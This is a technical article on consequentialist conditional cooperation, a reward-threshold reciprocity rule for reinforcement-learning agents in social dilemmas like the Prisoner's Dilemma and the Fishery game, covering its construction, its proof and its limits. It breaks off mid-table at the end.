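# Consequentialist conditional cooperation: reciprocity judged by one's own payoffs against a learned benchmark

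## Reciprocity when the partner's actions are hidden

Consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) is a rule for playing a long game with a partner who may or may not cooperate. The agent keeps a running total of its own reward and cooperates unless that total falls below what mutual cooperation should have produced by that point, in which case it defects. It never needs to see what its partner does. Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer of Facebook AI Research proposed the rule in October 2017 in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, and presented it as a poster the following year at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference.

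Consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) is meant for social dilemmas, games where everyone does better if all cooperate but each player gains by defecting on a cooperator. An older rule, tit-for-tat, already handles the simplest of these games well. CCC is designed to keep the strengths of tit-for-tat in games where players can't see their partner's actions, which tit-for-tat relies on.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat

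In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these numbers in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the book that made the game famous, and they are still the most common in the literature. If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A should defect whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both then get 1 when they could have had 3. Taking turns exploiting each other also earns less than mutual cooperation, since alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5.

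Repetition can change this, but only if the players don't know when the game will end. If they know which round is last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first round. When the end is unknown, defecting in one round can lower a player's payoffs in later ones.

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered this rule in two computer tournaments that Axelrod organized around 1980, the first with 14 entries and the second with 62, and it won both. Axelrod attributed its success to being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". It is nice because it never defects first. It retaliates at once (later writers often call this "provokable"), and it forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again. Its clarity matters because a partner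 who works out the rule can see that defecting won't benefit them. Tit-for-tat never outscores the partner it is playing, but it won the tournaments by getting other programs to cooperate.

The incentive is easy to check. Suppose each round counts *w* times as much as the one before, perhaps because the game might stop. Against a tit-for-tat partner:

- Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which is 3/(1 − *w*).
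- Defecting forever earns 5 once and 1 from then on, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). This is no improvement on cooperating once *w* reaches 1/2.
- Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − *w*²). This stops being an improvement once *w* reaches 2/3.

Axelrod showed that if neither of these two schemes beats steady cooperation, no other scheme does. With these payoffs, steady cooperation is therefore the best response to tit-for-tat as long as the next round counts at least two-thirds as much as the current one.

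Later work found that tit-for-tat's tournament success depended on the other entries and on the scoring. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs running again and repeated the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, helped by the many entrants who had read about the first tournament and written programs that would cooperate with rules of its type. In a field of 272 strategies, the best of the original entries came sixteenth, and it wasn't tit-for-tat. When Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, re-scored the first tournament as a two-stage contest, tit-for-tat won only 11% of the possible draws. These results don't affect the incentive argument above, which is what CCC uses from tit-for-tat.

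Mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and A defects once by accident. In the next round B retaliates, while A copies B's earlier move and cooperates. The round after that, A defects and B cooperates. They continue taking turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round, and a second accident can lead to steady mutual defection at 1 point a round. Axelrod knew about this and suggested answering a defection with only nine-tenths as much retaliation. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random across the whole field of strategies, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat lost its lead. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found that no single rule did well everywhere, though generosity helped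 when there was noise.

Misreading a partner's move causes much the same trouble as making the wrong move, and being unable to see the move at all is worse. Axelrod treated the difficulty of observing a partner's moves as a general limit on reciprocity. His example was a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which for years could not be agreed because explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. Speed also matters, because the longer a defection goes unanswered, the more worthwhile defecting appears. In a short adaptation of his book, Axelrod recalled that he started the project believing "one should be slow to anger", but concluded from the tournaments that a quick response works better.

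### When cooperation takes many steps

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one action is labeled "cooperate" and the other "defect". Few real situations have such labels, so researchers who want a more realistic model use Markov games. At every step, a Markov game is in some state, such as the positions of the players and of everything they might pick up. Both players act at once, and the state and their actions determine each player's reward and the next state, possibly with an element of chance. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a Markov game with a single state.

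A *policy* is a player's way of choosing actions: for anything the player might observe, it gives a probability for each available action. The *value function* gives the reward a player can expect over the long run if both players stick to particular policies. Peysakhovich and Lerer take it as an average per step,

$$V_i=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[\,r_i(1)+r_i(2)+\dots+r_i(n)\,]}{n},$$

where $r_i(k)$ is player $i$'s reward at step $k$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, given the starting state and the two policies. Many other authors add the rewards up instead and give later ones less weight.

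Writing a good policy by hand is hard in all but the smallest games, so researchers usually let a program find one. In *reinforcement learning*, the program acts, collects rewards, and gradually shifts toward the actions that earned more reward. In *self-play*, the program trains with another program that is learning in the same way, so nobody has to supply an opponent.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argued that defection in such a game is a property of a policy, not of any single step. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and either can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play. Firing earns no points itself, but it leaves more apples for the player who fires. Leibo and colleagues measured how often each policy used the beam, classed peaceful policies as cooperative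 and aggressive ones as defecting, and left those in between unclassified. They then matched the policies against one another and checked whether the resulting payoffs had the structure of a social dilemma. (They use the term a little more widely, to include games in which players defect only out of fear.) *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) takes much the same approach, defining cooperation and defection by two separate sets of policies.

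The players in Gathering also saw only part of the map, a window reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side. Under *partial observability*, a player's observation may leave out some of the state, some of what the partner did, or both. This assumption is standard in the field. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026), for example, starts from a two-player, partially observable Markov game.

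Peysakhovich and Lerer built a game called Fishery to illustrate the difficulty. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see across it. Young fish appear on each side and swim toward the other, maturing on the way. A young fish is worth 1 to whoever catches it and a mature one is worth 3, so an agent that lets a young fish go gives up 1 and gives its partner the chance to gain 3. Both do well if both let the young fish go, but each is tempted to catch every fish within reach.

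Tit-for-tat doesn't work here because the agent can't see all of its partner's moves, such as a step north on the far shore. Copying that step would be pointless anyway. Even if the agent could see the whole lake, it would have to work out whether the partner was going to catch the young fish or taking a detour toward a mature one. Peysakhovich and Lerer write that tit-for-tat requires both a perfect view of the partner's behavior and a perfect understanding of what each action will lead to.

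### Judging results instead of actions

The only sign of a greedy partner on the agent's own side of the lake is that fewer mature fish arrive. The agent can't tell from one empty stretch of water whether its partner is greedy or few fish happened to appear. Over a long game, though, a greedy partner lowers the agent's total catch, and CCC relies only on that total.

An agent following the rule learns two policies in training, a cooperative one that aims at the largest joint reward and a selfish one that serves as punishment. Neither policy requires memory of the past, and the reciprocity comes entirely from comparing the agent's running total of its own rewards with a threshold. The threshold is somewhat below the total expected from cooperation, to allow for bad luck. If the agent's total recovers, it cooperates again, so the rule is forgiving as well as provokable. It is less obvious whether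 the rule is also clear in Axelrod's sense, because the partner never sees the training process that produces the threshold.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this differs from tit-for-tat, even though the partner's actions aren't hidden there. A player can infer them from its own payoff, which is 3 or 5 if the partner cooperated and 0 or 1 if it defected. Suppose a CCC agent expects 3 points a round from mutual cooperation and sets its threshold at 2.5 a round. Its partner cooperates for eight rounds and then starts to defect.

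- After round 8 the agent has 24 points, against a threshold of 20.
- After round 9 it still has 24, and the threshold is 22.5. A tit-for-tat player would now retaliate. The CCC agent cooperates once more.
- After round 10 it has 24 against a threshold of 25, and in round 11 it defects.

An advantage of the delay is that a single accidental defection in round 9 would not have started a feud. But the delay also let the partner defect twice, instead of once, before the rule responded, and Axelrod's argument for responding quickly counts against the rule here.

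Peysakhovich and Lerer contrast CCC with rules that they call *intention-based*. An agent following an intention-based rule observes the partner's action when it is taken and estimates how it will affect future payoffs, without inferring what the partner is thinking. Their example is approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which they introduced a few months earlier in a companion paper, *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017). An agent using CCC responds to consequences after they happen, while one using an intention-based rule predicts them. Because both kinds of rule depend on consequences, the name "consequentialist" can mislead readers familiar with the term from moral philosophy.

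A game devised by the psychologist Fiery Cushman and colleagues illustrates the difference between judging a partner by results and judging by actions. One player has a sum of money to divide and chooses which of two dice determines the split. The "fair" die usually gives an even split, while the "unfair" die is unlikely to. If the player picks the fair die but the split comes out lopsided, a partner who judges by results considers this a defection, while one who judges by actions considers it cooperation because the player chose the fair die.

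Judging by results looks worse on a single throw, because it punishes bad luck. It makes more sense when there are many throws and the choice of die is hidden. Someone who keeps picking the unfair die will leave the other player with a poor average payoff, which that player can observe. How many throws this takes depends on how noisy the payoffs are.

### One game with a stranger

Peysakhovich and Lerer consider a designer who trains an agent to play a single game with a partner it has never trained with. The game may last a thousand steps, so the agent has time to punish and forgive, but it can't apply what it learns to a second game. They want the agent to cooperate with partners who always cooperate, avoid exploitation by partners who always defect, and give all other partners a reason to cooperate.

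This separates their work from two related lines of research. Game theorists had shown long before that cooperation can survive imperfect observation, but they mostly studied repeated matrix games and proved that suitable equilibria exist, without building a strategy that does well across many complex games. Other machine-learning researchers design agents that influence how a partner learns, which takes more than one game and can require knowing the partner's learning rule.

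It also explains why Peysakhovich and Lerer ask what an agent should commit to, which they treat as a different question from finding an equilibrium. They overstate the difference when they write that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium because the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate always. Against a tit-for-tat partner, unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat both earn 3 a round, so neither player gains by switching to unconditional cooperation. Axelrod's result implies that no other switch helps when *w* is at least 2/3, so the pair is then in equilibrium by the usual definition. Still, a designer controls only one of the two players, so it is reasonable to ask how that player's rule changes which strategy earns the other the most.

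Because the partner is a stranger, the agent has no record of the payoffs from cooperating with it. The agent has to rely on an estimate from training instead.

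## How the rule is built: two trained policies, simulated games and a threshold

Before it plays with an unfamiliar partner, a CCC agent needs a cooperative policy, a selfish policy and an estimate of the total payoff it should have received from cooperation by each step of the game. A designer gets all three from a simulator, a program that can run the whole game, including the parts the agent won't be able to see.

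### Two policies from self-play

Peysakhovich and Lerer train both policies through self-play and change only the reward. A selfish learner receives its own points, as is usual, and a cooperative learner receives its own points plus its partner's. In Fishery, a cooperative learner gets a higher reward by letting a young fish go, as long as its partner catches it later, so over many games it shifts toward leaving young fish alone. Each training run produces a pair of policies, one for each side of the lake.

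Each policy is a neural network. In Fishery, its input was the agent's own half of the lake, a 5-by-5 grid, and training took 40,000 games. In a two-player version of Pong, the input was the screen's pixels, and training took 38,000 games.

Many reinforcement-learning methods learn to predict future reward and use the prediction to judge whether an action turned out well. Peysakhovich and Lerer could not train cooperative policies in Fishery with these methods. They suspect that hidden information was the reason, because an agent that has just eaten a young fish and one that has just let a young fish swim away can have the same view of the water, though the second has more joint reward coming. They instead used a policy gradient method without such predictions, which makes actions more or less likely according to the rewards that followed them.

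Training on summed rewards requires knowing the partner's rewards. This is easy in a simulator, where the designer runs both sides, but would be hard for an agent that had to learn while playing with a stranger.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that doesn't need to see its partner's rewards. The agent learns to predict its own long-run reward from both players' actions, and also learns how the partner tends to respond to each of its moves. It then estimates the partner's reward by calculating what it would expect to earn in the partner's place. Adding this estimate to its own expected reward gives a cooperative policy, and subtracting it gives a hostile one for punishment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent was paired with a standard learner that had settled on mutual defection when playing against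 a copy of itself. The new pair earned a combined 5.99 a round, out of a possible 6, even when the agent learned both of its policies during play. The estimate works only if the two players have the same actions and similar incentives. The agent also has to see the partner's actions, which a CCC agent can't do in Fishery.

Self-play can fail to reach the best joint outcome, or it can produce selfish policies that a clever partner can exploit. The long-run theorem for CCC applies only to policies with neither flaw.

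### Two batches of simulated games

Once both policies are trained, the agent runs two batches of *k* simulated games, or rollouts. In the first batch, both players follow their cooperative policies. In the second, the agent follows the cooperative policy and its partner follows the selfish one, which shows what the agent earns while a partner exploits it. The agent records the running total of its payoffs after each step of every game.

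Peysakhovich and Lerer used two batches of 32 simulated games and advanced all 64 by one step for every step of the real game. A game of 1,000 steps therefore requires 64,000 simulated steps. They point out that the agent could instead compute its thresholds once, for the longest game it might play, and look them up afterwards. This takes much less computation, but any error from an unlucky batch then affects every later game.

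The simulated games begin from fresh starting positions rather than from the current state of the game. In Fishery, the agent could hardly start them from the current state, because it can't see where its partner and the fish on the far side are.

### The threshold

After $t$ steps, the threshold for the agent's total reward is

$$\hat{T}_t=(1-\alpha)\,\bar{R}^{\,CC}_t+\alpha\,\bar{R}^{\,CD}_t .$$

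Here $\bar{R}^{\,CC}_t$ is the *q*-th percentile of the agent's totals in the cooperative games, and $\bar{R}^{\,CD}_t$ is its average total in the games against a defector. Peysakhovich and Lerer write *q* as a fraction, so *q* = 0.1 means the tenth percentile, the total that about a tenth of the cooperative games fall below. The slack, alpha, is a number between 0 and 1 that moves the threshold from $\bar{R}^{\,CC}_t$ toward $\bar{R}^{\,CD}_t$, which is what an exploited agent would earn.

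At each step the agent compares its actual total payoff with this threshold and picks the policy for its next action. An ideal agent would use everything it had seen to compute the probability that its partner is cooperating. Peysakhovich and Lerer mention this option but consider it too hard to compute in many games.

At the start of a game, the agent's total and the threshold can both be zero. When the two are equal, the agent defects according to the paper's text but cooperates according to its pseudocode, so only the pseudocode is "nice" in Axelrod's sense at that point. Even under the pseudocode, an agent that has earned nothing will defect if the threshold is above zero. This can happen when a tenth of the simulated cooperative games have yet to earn a point, because the tenth percentile is then zero while the average against a defector may already be slightly positive. The pseudocode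 also advances the simulated games before the agent's first move, so a programmer has to make sure that the agent's total and the simulated totals cover the same number of steps.

### A worked example

Suppose that after 100 steps, ten simulated cooperative games have given the agent these invented totals:

52, 55, 57, 58, 60, 61, 62, 64, 66, 70

Suppose also that the agent averages 30 in its simulated games against a defector. Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate the threshold in Fishery with *q* = 0.1 and alpha = 0.05. At those settings the tenth percentile of the ten totals is the lowest, 52 (some software interpolates and gives a slightly higher figure), and the threshold is

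$$0.95\times 52+0.05\times 30=50.9 .$$

An agent with 56 points cooperates, even though it has earned less than the cooperative average of 60.5. An agent with 47 points defects. Other settings change these decisions:

| *q* | alpha | Threshold | Agent with 56 points | Agent with 47 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 50.9 | cooperates | defects |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 45.4 | cooperates | cooperates |
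| 0.5 | 0.05 | 58.5 | defects | defects |

Raising alpha makes the agent more lenient, while raising *q* makes it stricter. With alpha at 0.30, the agent tolerates a total of 47 points, lower than any of the ten cooperative games produced, so it will miss more defectors. With *q* at 0.5, four of the ten cooperative games would have triggered a false alarm, in which the agent punishes a cooperating partner. No setting removes both kinds of error unless the totals from cooperative games are well separated from the totals against defectors. In the Fishery illustration, most cooperative games stay above the threshold, and most games against a defector are soon below it.

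### Short games and long games

The percentile lowers the threshold more than alpha does early in a game, but alpha has the larger effect later. Suppose cooperation earns 0.6 points a step on average, cooperating with a defector earns 0.3, and luck gives the cooperative totals a standard deviation of 5 after 100 steps. If the totals follow a bell curve, the tenth percentile is about 6.4 points below the average, and an alpha of 0.05 lowers the threshold by a further 1.2. After 10,000 steps, the percentile lowers it by about 64 points and alpha by about 147. The effect of alpha grows in proportion to the game's length, while the spread grows only with the square root of the length because good and bad luck partly cancel (assuming that luck at one step has little to do with luck much later).

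When both players cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, luck plays no part and every game gives the same total, so *q* has no effect and all the leniency comes from alpha. A cooperator earns 3 points a round from another cooperator and 0 from a defector, so the threshold of 2.5 points a round in the earlier example corresponds to an alpha of one-sixth.

Because the agent compares totals, unused slack builds up, so the longer both players cooperate, the more defections the agent tolerates. With alpha at 0.05, the threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 2.85 per round. A partner can defect twice before the agent responds if they have cooperated for 20 rounds, and 53 times if they have cooperated for 1,000.

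The agent designed by Morri and colleagues keeps a running total of how much less the partner's moves were worth to it than a cooperative player's would have been. The total can't go below zero, so a partner with a long record of cooperation gets no more leeway than a new one.

### False alarms over a whole game

The percentile limits false alarms at any single step, but the agent checks its total at every step. If alpha were zero and *q* were 0.1, about a tenth of cooperative games would be below the threshold at any given step, and a larger share would fall below it at some point. Five independent checks, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm, have a 41% chance of producing at least one. Successive running totals are far from independent, so each extra check adds less risk than this, but the risk can still build up over the 1,000 checks in a 1,000-step game.

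Even the figure for a single step is approximate. The tenth percentile of 32 simulated games is roughly the fourth-lowest total. On average, about 12% of all cooperative games would fall below that total, but the share could easily be 6% or 18%, depending on which 32 games were simulated.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, call repeatedly applying a fixed test to growing data "a form of sequential p-hacking". Their test treats the evidence as the money of a gambler who keeps betting that the players are departing from expected behavior. If the players are behaving as expected, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 times the opening stake is at most 5%, however long the game lasts.

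Gauthier and colleagues also explain why a test of this kind needs some slack. Without a minimum size for the departures it looks for, they could be arbitrarily small, and the test might never reliably find them. But their bound on the average time to detection grows roughly with the inverse square of that minimum, so halving the minimum makes the bound about four times as long.

A CCC agent couldn't use their test for repeated games unchanged, because the test uses every player's actions. The agent also has less need for a strict limit on false alarms than a monitor that stops at the first alarm, because it can go back to cooperating. But the percentile isn't the chance that a cooperative partner gets through a whole game without being punished.

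### Partners who cooperate differently

Peysakhovich and Lerer intend the slack to allow for three kinds of variation unrelated to defection: random rewards, different starting positions, and a partner whose cooperative policy differs from the one the agent trained with. The simulated games include random rewards and varied starting positions, so the percentile measures their effect directly. But both sides in those games play policies from the agent's own training, so the leniency needed for an unfamiliar partner who cooperates differently is a guess.

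How much this matters depends on the game. According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), even policies trained with the same algorithm may fail to cooperate with each other if they started from different random seeds. Researchers measure the problem by comparing agents' scores with their training partners to their scores with partners from other training runs. A large gap means, according to *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their training. But in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five separate training runs did about as well with partners from other runs as with their own training partners.

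Fishery is probably closer to the driving case, since each agent stays on its own side and leaving young fish alone takes no agreement. In a game where two cooperators must agree on who goes left and who goes right, an agent that sees only its low total could mistake a willing partner with the opposite habit for a defector. Peysakhovich and Lerer exclude such games from their theory by assuming that any cooperative policy works with any other. A designer who isn't sure this holds could train several pairs and mix them in the simulated cooperative games, so that the percentile reflects some of the differences between partners.

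### How cooperation returns

How soon a CCC agent resumes cooperation depends largely on the partner. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example, the agent was about to defect in round 11 with 24 points. If the partner cooperates in that round, the partner earns 0 and the agent earns 5. The agent then has 29 points, which is above the threshold of 27.5, so it cooperates again in round 12. Peysakhovich and Lerer call making up the shortfall in this way "giving flowers to apologize". In a richer game, anything that raises the agent's reward would have the same effect.

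The longer the partner keeps defecting, the more rounds it must then cooperate before the agent does too. If it defects through round 20, both players earn 1 point a round while the threshold rises by 2.5. The agent then has 34 points against a threshold of 50, and the partner must cooperate for seven rounds, earning nothing, before the agent cooperates. A tit-for-tat player would cooperate after a single cooperative move, however long the defection had lasted.

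Two CCC agents could get stuck at this point. If both have fallen below their thresholds in this game, each earns 1 a round and falls further behind, and their rule has no step in which either cooperates as an apology.

Some agents punish for a fixed time instead. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 working draft by Clifton and Riché, describes an agent that tests whether its partner's actions fit those of a cooperative learner. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, an agent that detects a defection punishes for one episode and then returns to its cooperative policy. The agent designed by Morri and colleagues punishes for a set number of steps and then resets its count to zero. Both agents always try cooperation again, but their designers have to choose a punishment long enough to cancel what the partner gained. Under CCC, the size of the shortfall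 determines how long the punishment lasts. Both agents also need to see their partner's actions.

A single threshold can cause trouble of a different kind in games where cooperating takes many steps. Peysakhovich and Lerer imagine a room in which cooperating means walking to the left side and defecting means walking to the right. An agent whose total hovers around the threshold would keep turning back, and might earn nothing in the middle of the room even with a willing partner. Their remedy is to use one threshold for leaving cooperation and a higher one for resuming it. As average rewards per step, these are

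$$T_D=(1-\alpha_D)\,\rho_{CC}+\alpha_D\,\rho_{CD},\qquad T_C=(1-\alpha_C)\,\rho_{CC}+\alpha_C\,\rho_{CD},\qquad \alpha_D>\alpha_C .$$

Here $\rho_{CC}$ is the agent's payoff rate (its long-run average reward per step) when both players cooperate, and $\rho_{CD}$ is its payoff rate when it cooperates with a defector. The agent starts punishing when its average reward falls below $T_D$ and stops only when that average rises above $T_C$.

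In the Prisoner's Dilemma, setting $\alpha_D$ to 0.2 and $\alpha_C$ to 0.1 gives thresholds of 2.4 and 2.7 points a round. An agent that drops just below the lower threshold after 100 rounds has about 240 points. If its partner cooperates from then on, the agent needs 14 rounds of defection to get above the higher threshold, compared with 131 if the drop comes after 1,000 rounds. These longer stretches of defection give the agent time to walk across the room, but they also mean that a late false alarm harms a cooperative partner much more than an early one. Peysakhovich and Lerer expect a single threshold to be enough in practice for most games, and give Pong and a coin-collecting game as examples.

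## What the proof guarantees and where it is silent

In a real game, a CCC agent recalculates its threshold at every step. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove their theorem for a simpler agent, which compares its average reward per step with one fixed number:

$$T=(1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC}+\alpha\,\rho_{CD},\qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

As before, $\rho_{CC}$ and $\rho_{CD}$ are a cooperating agent's payoff rates with a cooperator and with a defector. The agent follows its cooperative policy while its average is above $T$ and its selfish policy otherwise. The theorem has two parts, both about the long run:

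- **Cooperation Wins.** If the partner always follows its cooperative policy, both players' average rewards approach the rates they would get from constant mutual cooperation.
- **Defecting Doesn't Pay.** If the partner plays in a way that leaves the agent with a long-run average below $T$, the partner earns no more in the long run than it would from mutual defection.

With the standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and an alpha of 0.05, $T$ is 2.85. A partner who always cooperates earns 3 a round, while one who always defects brings both players' averages down toward 1. The theorem assumes that all payoff rates are known exactly, so it doesn't cover errors in estimating them.

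### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that rewards per step are bounded and that the game is *reward-ergodic*, meaning that any pair of policies has a definite long-run payoff rate regardless of the starting state. Reward-ergodicity excludes games with irreversible mistakes. If greedy fishing could empty the lake for good, even perfect cooperators would earn nothing afterwards, and the agent's average payoff would no longer reflect how its partner was behaving.

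A game is reward-ergodic if every pair of policies eventually leads into the same single set of states and stays there, which is known as the unichain condition. Tsitsiklis's *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs* shows that even with a single decision-maker, determining whether the condition fails is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Taken literally, reward ergodicity is also very demanding, because it applies even to silly policies. For example, an agent that never left the corner of the lake where it started might catch more or fewer fish depending on the corner. The proof relies mainly on the policies the players actually use, so a designer who understands the game can often judge whether the assumption is close enough.

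Cooperative policies must also be interchangeable. If two pairs of policies each produce the highest joint reward, then a player from one pair must also produce it with a player from the other. This rules out games where cooperators must share a convention, such as who goes left and who goes right. Both inventors of CCC later worked on such games. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes one in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score a point if their choices match. Agents from separate training runs failed to coordinate. None of the training methods compared in *OvercookedV2* (2025) solved the same problem in a cooking game.

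Interchangeable policies can divide the rewards differently. Suppose that each round the partner can take a coin or leave it for the agent, and the coin is worth the same to both. Both choices give the same joint reward, so a partner who always takes the coin counts as fully cooperative. But if the agent trained with partners who left the coin, its average payoff could stay below $T$. Cooperation Wins therefore applies to a partner who gives the agent the payoff it expects from cooperation, which interchangeability alone doesn't ensure.

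The two selfish policies must form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could earn more by changing its policy alone. Both players must also earn less from these policies than from cooperation. The policies in the theorem choose actions from the current observation only. When part of the game is hidden, a partner who remembers earlier observations may do better than any partner without memory, so the equilibrium must also hold against partners with memory.

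Finally, a player whose partner always cooperates must not lose anything by mixing selfish play into its own cooperation. This is true in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each defection against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3. It is false in the earlier example of the room, where an agent that keeps turning back may earn nothing. For games like this, Peysakhovich and Lerer assume only that mixing does no harm if the agent switches policies at most once every *k* steps, for some number *k*. The version of CCC with two thresholds switches this rarely because its stretches of cooperation and defection get longer as the game goes on.

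### Why a cooperating partner gets the cooperative rate

The proof of Cooperation Wins tracks the agent's surplus, which is its total reward minus $T$ times the number of steps so far. The agent cooperates whenever the surplus is positive.

1. $T$ is lower than $\rho_{CC}$. A defecting partner raises its own payoff but lowers the joint total, so the agent must earn less with a defector than with a cooperator.
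2. If the partner always cooperates, the agent averages at least $\rho_{CC}$ whether it cooperates, defects or switches between the two. This follows from the assumption about mixing. The surplus therefore keeps growing and eventually exceeds any given number.
3. Now suppose both players cooperate from some step onward. Reward ergodicity implies that after a certain number of further steps, $t_0$, the agent's average since that point will almost certainly stay above $T$ for good.
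4. Only those $t_0$ steps could then push the surplus below zero, and they can reduce it only by a limited amount. If no reward is larger than $r_{max}$ in either direction, a surplus of $2t_0r_{max}$ is enough to cover them.
5. Once the surplus is that large, the agent will almost certainly never defect again. Its earlier defections are finite in number and make no difference to the long-run average, so both players get their cooperative rates.

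"Almost certainly" here means with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, at the price of a larger $t_0$.

The published proof has two small gaps. First, it requires a surplus of only $t_0r_{max}$, which covers the rewards the agent might lose but not the rise in the threshold over the same steps. Doubling the surplus fixes this. Second, the proof assumes that an agent that switches between policies has a definite payoff rate, although the paper defines reward ergodicity only for fixed policies. Neither gap matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agent earns at least 3 in every round with a cooperator and so never falls below $T$.

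### Why lasting exploitation doesn't pay

Defecting Doesn't Pay has a shorter proof. If the agent's average settles below $T$, there was a last step at which it was above $T$. After that step the agent plays only its selfish policy. Because the two selfish policies form an equilibrium, the partner can't average more than its mutual-defection rate against that policy. However much the partner gained before then, the gain is finite and doesn't change its average over an infinite game.

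This argument applies only if the agent's average stays below $T$ permanently, so it doesn't cover a partner who defects but keeps the average at or just above $T$.

### Defecting within the slack

The paper doesn't calculate how much such a partner can gain, but the amount follows from the standard payoffs. Suppose the partner defects in a share *f* of rounds and the agent always cooperates. The agent averages 3(1 − *f*) a round and the partner averages 3(1 − *f*) + 5*f*, or 3 + 2*f*. Since $T$ is 3(1 − α), the agent stays above it as long as *f* is less than α. With α at 0.05, a partner can defect in almost 5% of rounds forever without the agent responding. The partner then earns about 3.10 a round and the agent about 2.85.

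No partner can do better than this in the long run. *Good Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Akin, 2016) proves a general result about players who act on running average payoffs, which implies that a partner's long-run average against CCC can't exceed 3 + 2α. While the agent's average is above $T$, the agent loses a point and a half for every point the partner gains beyond mutual cooperation, which quickly uses up the slack. The agent defects when its average is below $T$, and the partner then earns at most 1 a round.

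Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore claim slightly too much when they conclude that CCC makes cooperation a better long-run strategy than defection for the partner. With a small alpha, full cooperation does beat constant defection, earning 3 per round against 1. But the best response is to defect occasionally, which earns up to 2α more per round than full cooperation. At an alpha of 0.05 this is a gain of about 3%, which may be too small for many partners to find or bother with. The slack that permits it is also useful, because a partner who defects by accident in 3% of rounds won't provoke lasting punishment.

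Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, analyzed the same trade-off in law. A tax authority finds that someone has failed to report income but can't tell evasion from an honest oversight. Suppose honest people make such mistakes at a known rate, and the authority punishes an offense only when the person's past rate of offenses exceeds that rate by some margin. If the margin is fixed, a person can add deliberate offenses at a rate equal to half the margin and be punished only a finite number of times. With no margin, the authority will punish even an honest person infinitely often.

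Rubinstein solved this with a margin that shrinks as the record gets longer. If honest mistakes occur at rate *a*, the margin after *t* periods is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2k\,a(1-a)\,\ln\ln t}{t}},\qquad k>1.$$

With *a* at 10% and *k* at 1.1, the margin is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 periods and 0.2 points after 100,000. It shrinks slowly enough that an honest person eventually stops being punished, but any steady rate of deliberate offenses ends up exceeding it.

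A CCC agent could shrink its alpha in a similar way. The percentile in its practical threshold isn't enough without alpha, even though the leniency it adds per step also shrinks over time. If luck follows a bell curve, the tenth percentile is always about 1.3 standard deviations below the average, and in an endless game bad luck will repeatedly exceed any fixed number of standard deviations. So with alpha at zero, false alarms about a cooperating partner would never stop for good. They would eventually stop if alpha shrank slowly enough, but a shrinking alpha would also leave less and less room for an inaccurate benchmark.

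### When the slack is too large

The theorem allows any alpha between 0 and 1, but large values let a constant defector exploit the agent repeatedly. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, an alpha above 2/3 puts $T$ below 1, the payoff from mutual defection. An agent punishing a constant defector earns 1 a round, so its average climbs back above $T$ and it cooperates again. The defector then exploits it, its average falls, and the cycle repeats.

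With α at 0.9, $T$ is 0.3. The agent ends up cooperating with the defector in 70% of rounds, earning 0 in those and 1 in the rest. The defector averages 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, which is more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. A constant defector earns 12α − 7 when α is above 2/3, and this exceeds 3 when α is above 5/6.

| Alpha | T | Partner always cooperates | Partner defects just within the slack | Partner always defects |
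|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.85 | 3 | 3.10 | 1 |
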